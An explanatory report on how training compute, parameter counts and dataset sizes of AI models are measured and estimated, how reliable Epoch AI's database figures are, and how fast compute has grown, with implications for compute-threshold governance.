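# Training compute, parameters and data across countries: what the trends show and how far they can guide AI governance

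## What do training compute, parameter counts and dataset sizes measure?

Training compute, parameter count and dataset size are the usual measures of how large an artificial intelligence (AI) model is and how much went into making it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. The parameter count is how many adjustable numbers the model contains, and dataset size is how much text or other material it learned from. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these figures in a public database that covers over 3,700 models and goes back to 1950, according to its overview page *AI scaling* (2026). Analysts use such records to compare countries and developers, and governments use them to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

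### From text to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the model's own numbers, called parameters or weights. The result is a probability for every possible next piece of text. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares the parameters to knobs. Training starts with the knobs at more or less random settings and turns them a little at a time until the predictions improve.

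A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Our World in Data puts the average at about four tokens for every three English words, but the amount of text in a token varies because each developer chooses how it divides text into tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 3.94 characters of English per token for Llama 3, against 3.17 for Llama 2. A trillion Llama 3 tokens of English therefore hold about a quarter more text than a trillion Llama 2 tokens.

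Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually call the stages after pretraining "post-training".

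For years, the stages after pretraining added little to total training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind staff, puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

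### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second.) Chips can do this arithmetic with more or fewer digits of precision, and lower-precision operations are faster, but by convention every operation counts the same. *Issue Brief*, which sets out counting principles for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends this convention. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the database's entries are produced, also follows it.

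For most language models, an outsider can get a good count without any access to the chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule that needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six in 6ND comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction for a token. The computer uses each parameter about once, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs two calculations at every layer, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on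 the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs before it can move on to the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, bringing the total to 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published everything the rule requires. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

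6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The company used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which delivered about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that pace, the run would take about 67 days without interruptions.

The rule works equally well for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. This agreement is limited evidence for the rule, since developers may well have used it to calculate the figures they publish. A better test is in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added up the operations layer by layer for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND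 estimates.

In the rule for estimating training compute, D is the number of tokens processed, which can differ from the size of the dataset. Training on the same text twice doubles D and the compute but leaves the dataset the same size. The rule also omits most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of text the model handles at once. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues implies that attention adds only about 4% to the rule's estimate at the 8,192-token sequences of standard pretraining, but about two thirds at the 131,072-token sequences of the later long-context stage.

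### Total and active parameters

The derivation assumed that the model uses every parameter to process every token. This is true of dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B but not of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The unused parameters require no arithmetic, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Epoch AI counts parameters this way, and so does *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data that estimates compute for a range of open models.

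The difference between total and active parameters can be large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer parameter counts from how many facts a model has stored, includes ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B from the Chinese company Baidu. As its name indicates, the model has 300 billion parameters in total, of which 47 billion are active. Putting the total into the formula would overstate the training compute more than sixfold.

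Total parameters still matter for running the model, since the machine has to hold all of them in memory. But readers can infer very little about training compute from a headline such as "a trillion-parameter model" unless it also gives the active count.

### Why the three quantities move together

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to its parameter count, its data and its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as any of the three grows, as long as the other two don't limit performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. Expanding the model while the data stays fixed, or the reverse, soon brings diminishing returns. Their results favoured using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

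Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They blamed the disagreement partly on the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs on little data look worse than they needed to, and partly on its reliance on very small models. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

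The equation they fitted to their runs makes the reason visible:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant is the minimum loss, which scaling can't reduce. The middle term shrinks only with more parameters and the last only with more data. For Gopher, the middle term is about 0.05 and the last is 0.25, so adding parameters alone could have lowered Gopher's loss by at most 0.05. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the middle term to 0.08, but its extra data cuts the last to 0.16, so its predicted loss is lower overall.

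The exact constants are less certain than the broad result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The finding that parameters and tokens should grow equally with compute has held up better. In its own experiments for Llama 3, Meta found that the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53, close to the 0.5 that equal growth implies. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta's fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters, which is why the model has 405 billion.

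The 6ND rule gives the compute once a developer has chosen N and D, and the scaling laws indicate which N and D make the best use of a given amount of compute. Developers of smaller models mostly depart from those values. A small model is cheap to run, so it can be worth training it far past the point where a larger model would have made better use of the compute. *UberWeb* puts the training compute of Qwen3-8B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times the compute of GPT-3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Ranking models or countries by parameter count can therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by compute.

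### What the counts leave out

Training compute, parameter count and dataset size each describe one finished model. They exclude most of the work that leads to it, such as small-scale experiments, runs abandoned when they go wrong and models that are never released. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving discarded versions out of training compute, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly contain anything from them.

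A developer's published training runs are a poor guide to the size of its research programme, because they omit a large part of its compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less fully than a big final run does.

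Training compute figures can also omit the computation used to produce a model's training data. Developers increasingly train on text generated by other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computation equal to about 25% of the model's pretraining compute, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting conventions differ on synthetic data, but the figure for a student model normally leaves out the teacher's training. A model's listed training compute can therefore be much lower than the total computation used to develop it.

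Dataset size, counted in tokens, does not measure the quality of the data. For Llama 3, Meta removed duplicates, used classifiers to select good text and adjusted the mixture until about a quarter of the tokens were mathematics and reasoning. If Meta had instead used 15 trillion tokens of unfiltered web pages, the dataset size D and the compute estimate 6ND would have been the same, but the model would presumably have been worse.

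Inference is the computation a model uses each time it answers. It needs only forward passes, so it takes roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Inference compute used to affect only running costs, but reasoning models write out their working at length before they reply, and their answers improve with more of it. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's benchmark data, that a hundredfold increase in inference compute gave roughly the same gain as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore perform quite differently for two users with different budgets.

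### Why governments took an interest

Policymakers use these numbers despite these gaps partly because compute can be counted. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) named compute, data and algorithmic advances as the fundamental factors behind progress in machine learning, and focused on compute because it is the easiest of the three to quantify.

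More importantly, a developer usually knows its compute budget in advance, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, because it knows how many chips it has and how long it means to use them. An authority can therefore ask for the figure before training starts, whereas capability tests have to wait until the model exists. Epoch AI adds that auditors can check the figure afterwards and that it is comparable across organisations.

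Compute is also expensive, which limits the number of leading developers. Epoch AI's overview estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Those sums cover running models for customers as well as training them, but they give an idea of who can afford a very large training run. A rule that applies only above some amount of training compute will exempt nearly everyone else. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says regulators increasingly use such thresholds to identify models of potential concern. The developers in the Frontier Model Forum accept the practice for now, but would prefer thresholds based more directly on what models can do, once methods for that have matured.

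## Where do the figures come from, and how accurate are they?

Most published comparisons of training compute rely on the same database. Epoch AI compiles it from papers, company announcements, news reports and suggestions from outsiders, and anyone can download it for free. In late 2026 it listed 3,731 models, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields. Epoch AI keeps separate databases for chips and data centres.

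### What the database contains

A model qualifies for the database if reliable documentation of it exists, if it learns from data, and if somebody has actually trained it. That lets in a lot of minor models, so analysts usually narrow the list to the notable ones. Our World in Data counted 1,102 of these in December 2026. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a notable model meets at least one of these conditions:

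- It was the best existing model at a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark.
- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has comparable historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as the models that meet the other conditions.

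The cost condition gets stricter over time. Once the most expensive model has cost $500 million, for instance, a new one has to cost at least $5 million to qualify. The citation condition is less settled than it looks, since Epoch AI's FAQ page sets the threshold at 1,000 citations. The last condition is openly a matter of judgement, so a count of notable models depends partly on what Epoch AI's staff came across and thought important.

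Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, with only 215 entries from that period. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new releases every week and adds the most prominent ones within days or weeks, but lesser-known models can take months to appear. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute, so small models are underrepresented in the data.

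Published charts often use two other subsets. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold. Frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the top-ten definition, while *Records* uses the top five. A top-five trend line will sit higher than a top-ten one, so comparing two "frontier" trends requires knowing which definition each uses.

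Two of the best-known publications of these figures take them from Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data's interactive chart, *Notable AI models*, uses a copy from 26 November 2026. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses one from 12 February 2026 and warns that the dataset is not a census. Agreement among the three reflects a shared set of estimates, so a mistake in the database would show up in all of them. Differences between them are often due only to the date. For example, an undated summary by Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By December 2026, Our World in Data listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

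### Five ways to find a model's training compute

The most reliable figure is one that the developer publishes, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI enters such figures directly.

Next best is operation counting, which needs the model's architecture and the amount of training data. For language models this is the 6ND rule. Other kinds of model need a more general version, which Sevilla and colleagues write as:

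Training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The factors of two and three have the same origin as in 6ND, where they multiply to give the six. The formula uses connections instead of parameters because many image models apply the same parameters at every position in a picture. One parameter can then be used in thousands of multiplications per image, so 6ND would greatly underestimate the compute.

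An analyst who knows the chips but not the architecture can use the hardware method instead, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes alongside operation counting:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the fraction of it that goes into useful arithmetic. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers seldom report utilisation, so analysts usually have to assume a value. Epoch AI therefore prefers operation counting when it has the choice.

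Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published enough for both methods. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reprints Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. That figure already combines the number of chips with the training time, and it comes to 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta's chips delivered about 400 trillion, so utilisation was about 40%:

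(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The operation count was 3.8 × 10^25, so the hardware estimate is about 16% higher. The two would match if average utilisation had been 35%. Meta's figure of 400 trillion covers only the main run when it was going well, while the chip-hours probably also include interruptions and some later training that 6ND leaves out. Without Meta's utilisation figure, an outsider would have had to assume the typical 30 to 50%, which gives a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25.

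For the earlier Llama 2 70B, the estimate based on chip hours is instead about 8% below the operation count. In its notes, *Records* uses 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips and an assumed 40% utilisation to get 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with an operation count of 8.4 × 10^23. Discrepancies of this size are small compared with the differences between models, which are often tenfold or more.

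Most hardware estimates start from less information. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI said that the iGPT-L version took roughly 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips to train, but did not say which number format the training used. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Cost is an even weaker starting point for estimating compute. If a developer reports spending $2 million on its final training run, that would buy a million chip-hours at $2 per H100-hour, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At $4 per hour, it would buy half as much. The larger problem is that a reported cost may cover the whole project. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, includes cost breakdowns from two developers. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite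 3 8B model, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. The enterprise AI company Writer put its model at $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and the rest for research and development. Treating these totals as the cost of the final run would overstate IBM's compute about fivefold and Writer's by perhaps a quarter.

The cost figures in Epoch AI's database can't be used to check its compute figures. Epoch AI estimates those costs from the price of the hardware and the energy it used, so they share most of their inputs with the compute estimates.

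When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undocumented model's score. It checks the result by holding back some of the scores, and also considers what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

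This method estimates how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the same scores. If a developer can get those scores with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, which for the leading models of 2024 meant models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark performance, because the estimates are themselves derived from benchmark scores. The database labels each figure with its method so that users can filter out these estimates.

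### Number formats, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Number precision doesn't affect an operation count, because every operation counts the same, but it does affect the hardware method, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8, twice its BF16 speed. An analyst who wrongly assumed FP8 for Llama 3.1 405B would have got 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer doesn't name the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one for the period and hardware type, which before 2019 was usually 32-bit. A language model now helps to classify formats from the documentation, and it was wrong for 4% of a test set of 192 models.

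Fine-tuned models raise a different problem, because the database includes the pretraining of any base model in a model's training compute. A university that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on a handful of chips would therefore be listed with a model trained on 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a sensible measure of the computation that went into the model, but a very misleading measure of how much the university could afford. About a fifth of the database's entries, 709 models, name a base model, while only 260 have a separate figure for fine-tuning compute. Epoch AI excluded fine-tuned models from a study of growth in frontier models, and anyone using the database to compare developers would be wise to exclude them too.

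Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to account for. *Records* lists no separate field for it, and developers rarely report how much they did. If they publish only parameters and pretraining tokens, an operation count covers only pretraining and gives a minimum. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, where reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out would make the total about 17% too low. If a model used equal compute for both stages, the total would be 50% too low. The hardware method avoids this error if the reported chip-hours cover every stage. Benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning, but they can't show how much of the compute it used.

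### How wrong the figures can be

Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label. According to its *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% intervals since June 2024, meaning the true value should fall within the range nine times out of ten.

| Label | Error either way | What it requires | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reports the value, or the calculation needs at most a narrow assumption, such as utilisation of 30–50% | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
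| Likely | 10 times | Some important detail is ambiguous | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for details such as hardware and training time | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "Likely" rather than "Confident". Its developers said that they trained it for a week on one V100 chip, but they didn't give the number format or say whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Those two details could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is rated "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports for both the hardware and the duration.

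A single confidence label covers parameters, dataset size and training compute, and it reflects whichever is least certain, usually compute. A model can therefore be labelled "Speculative" even when its parameter count is known exactly.

These intervals are wide enough that some models may be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose that one model's estimate is ten times another's, and that errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the second model actually used more compute is under 1% if both estimates are "Confident", about 12% if both are "Likely", and about 22% if both are "Speculative".

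Trends across many models are much more reliable than comparisons of two, because independent errors largely cancel. On the same assumptions, the average of 100 "Likely" estimates (on the logarithmic scale) has a standard error of about 15%. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the estimates share. If Epoch AI assumed too high a utilisation for a whole generation of models, every hardware estimate in that generation would be too high by the same factor. The intervals are also Epoch AI's own judgement, and can't be checked against true figures for models whose developers publish nothing.

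### The missing half

The database has no compute figure for about half of the notable models. Our World in Data points out that many of these are the newest leading models, which attract the most interest. Across the whole database, 38% of models have a figure for training compute. Fewer have the inputs needed to estimate compute from hardware. The number of chips is available for 23% of models, the training time for 15% and utilisation for 2%.

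A list of the largest known models can therefore leave out some of the largest models. The top seven in December 2026 all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, so its absence seems more likely to be due to missing figures than to small training runs.

Parameter counts look better covered than compute, at 64% of the database, because research papers and open releases routinely state them. But for the leading closed models, compute is better covered. Analysts can estimate it roughly from outside evidence such as chip purchases and benchmark scores, but they have much less to go on for parameters or data. Stanford HAI notes that the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and that frontier developers stopped reporting theirs over the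 same period. It thinks the reported figures probably understate real growth. Dataset sizes have the same reporting gap.

Dataset sizes are also harder to compare because the unit depends on the type of model: tokens for language models, pictures for image models and time steps for game-playing systems. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) warns that only figures within one domain are directly comparable.

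### Developers disclose less than they did

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, since Wan and colleagues changed all but nine of the questions for 2025.

Other evidence suggests that disclosure really did decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, compared with 30% in 2025. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

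The 13 companies averaged 26% on the compute questions. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run, and neither trains models close to the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on these questions. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models with the highest compute estimates disclose the least. They suggest that companies see their spending on compute as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer gave the size of their training data.

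*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 criteria, all about pretraining, to 41 releases of open models. It then compared successive releases within ten model families. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Releases lost credit on compute criteria ten times and gained it six times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last few releases. Meta's fell from 10 for the first Llama to 6 for Llama 2, then rose to 8 for Llama 3.1.

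Only two of the 41 releases met the strict criterion for final training compute, though some of the developers who failed it had published chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail about the method. Outsiders can still estimate compute for most of the releases with the 6ND rule, because 37 gave the size of their data and anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public. This is usually impossible for closed models. The two Chinese companies in the 2025 index both release their weights and most of the American ones don't, so the missing figures also distort comparisons between countries.

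## How fast have compute, parameters and data grown worldwide?

Training compute has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. Language model training datasets have grown somewhat more slowly. Parameter counts rose steeply until about 2022, but since then published figures have been a poor guide to the size of the largest models.

### Training compute since 1952

Sevilla and colleagues (2022) described three trends in the training compute of 121 milestone models released between 1952 and 2022. Until 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, about as fast as chips improved. The doubling time then fell to 5.7 months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In late 2015 a separate group of much larger models appeared, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months.

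The large-model trend had the weakest evidence of the three. Sevilla and colleagues chose its 16 models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule, and acknowledged that the slower growth might be noise. But separating the large models helped to explain why earlier estimates had disagreed so widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, using 15 systems from 2012 onwards. A later analysis found that growth had almost stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The period in the OpenAI analysis ended with the jump to very large models, which is where the later comparison began.

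### How analysts fit a growth rate

Growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line if the vertical axis of the chart shows the logarithm of compute. Analysts therefore fit the line

log10(compute) = a + b × release date

where the slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b. For the largest language models b is about 0.7, which makes the factor about 5. The doubling time follows from it:

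doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(yearly factor)

Growth of 5 times a year means a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months. The doubling times of 21.3, 5.7 and 9.9 months correspond to growth of about 1.5, 4.3 and 2.3 times a year. Amodei and Hernandez's doubling time of 3.4 months corresponds to growth of more than 11 times a year.

Analysts usually estimate a slope's uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset, and then fit the line again. They repeat this several hundred times, and the middle 90% of the slopes gives a 90% interval.

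If every estimate in the database were double the true value, the trend line would be higher but the growth rate would be the same. A shared error distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time, for example if analysts overestimated compute more for recent models than for old ones.

### The rate depends on which models count

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 compute estimates, more than three times as many as in 2022, and fitted separate trend lines for different groups of models. All the periods end in May 2024.

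| Sample | From | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |
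| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 |

Epoch AI summarised these trends as compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Language models, at 9.5 times a year, are the obvious exception. Epoch AI attributes their faster growth to catching up, since they started out small and overtook the largest game-playing and image systems around the time of GPT-3. Once they were the largest models, their compute could grow only as fast as the field's biggest budgets and chip clusters allowed.

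The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Epoch AI's earlier rule, which selected models well above the average for their period, would have given growth of 3.7 times a year on the same data instead of 5.3. The number of models in the ranking makes little difference, since any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.2 and 5.4.

Growth in training compute at the frontier slowed around 2018, though the date and size of the change are uncertain. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its main estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Growth may have slowed because early deep learning experiments used far less hardware than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters,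 but Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

The 2026 figures for growth in training compute are close to those of 2024. Our World in Data estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, gives 5 times a year since 2020 for the top five language models, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5 times a year, but its data come from Epoch AI too.

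The difference between growing 4 and 5 times a year compounds to a factor of almost four over six years.

### The largest known training runs

A simple way to test a growth rate is to project it forward from one large model and compare the result with later models. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, starting from GPT-3. The table extends the test to 2026. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of language models, and the last column shows the compute expected at each release date if it had grown 4 times a year from GPT-3.

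| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
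| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

Every estimate is within a factor of 2.5 of the line for growth of 4 times a year, even though some of the estimates could be wrong by more than that. Growth of 5 times a year fits the recent models less well, because it would have put the largest model of September 2026 at about 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, record training compute rose about 3,000-fold, or 3.6 times a year.

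The choice of starting point explains some of the gap between 3.6 and 5. GPT-3 was trained with nearly three times the compute of the next largest language model, Google's Meena, and more than nine times that of T5-11B. Starting from such an outlier gives a slower growth rate than fitting a line through all the models.

The figure of 5 times a year may also be slightly out of date. On the dashboard, the top-five trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at that rate. This suggests the fit includes few, if any, models released in 2026.

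### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the training run, so the growth rates of these factors also multiply. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each factor for the top ten models since 2018. Its ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Driver | Growth per year | Range | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
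| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Each share is the logarithm of that factor's growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The three rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year. This is a little below the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI got by fitting compute directly, because the chip counts and training times come from partly different sets of models. Better utilisation may have multiplied growth by another 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had a utilisation figure.

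Training runs use far more chips than they did in 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 chips that year with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. That is about six times Meta's number, but the estimated compute is 25 times as high. Faster chips, a longer run and better utilisation would together have to account for the remaining factor of four. If OpenAI's run lasted 100 days on 100,000 chips, each chip would have needed to perform 2.7 times as many useful operations per second as Meta's did, which is plausible for a newer generation of chip.

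Longer runs can't keep contributing in the same way. Epoch AI finds that training time for the top five language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and according to Stanford HAI leading runs now exceed 100 days. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and have more time, or start later with better chips and better methods. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, and that improved methods make each operation 3 times as productive. A year's delay then makes the money about 4.05 times as effective, so a run of T years that ends on a fixed date is worth

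T × 4.05^(–T)

This reaches its maximum at T = 1 / ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). A longer run would produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later. Epoch AI's interval for this limit is wide, at 6 to 14 months, mostly because the rate of improvement in methods is so uncertain. Once runs reach the limit, further growth in compute has to come from more or faster chips.

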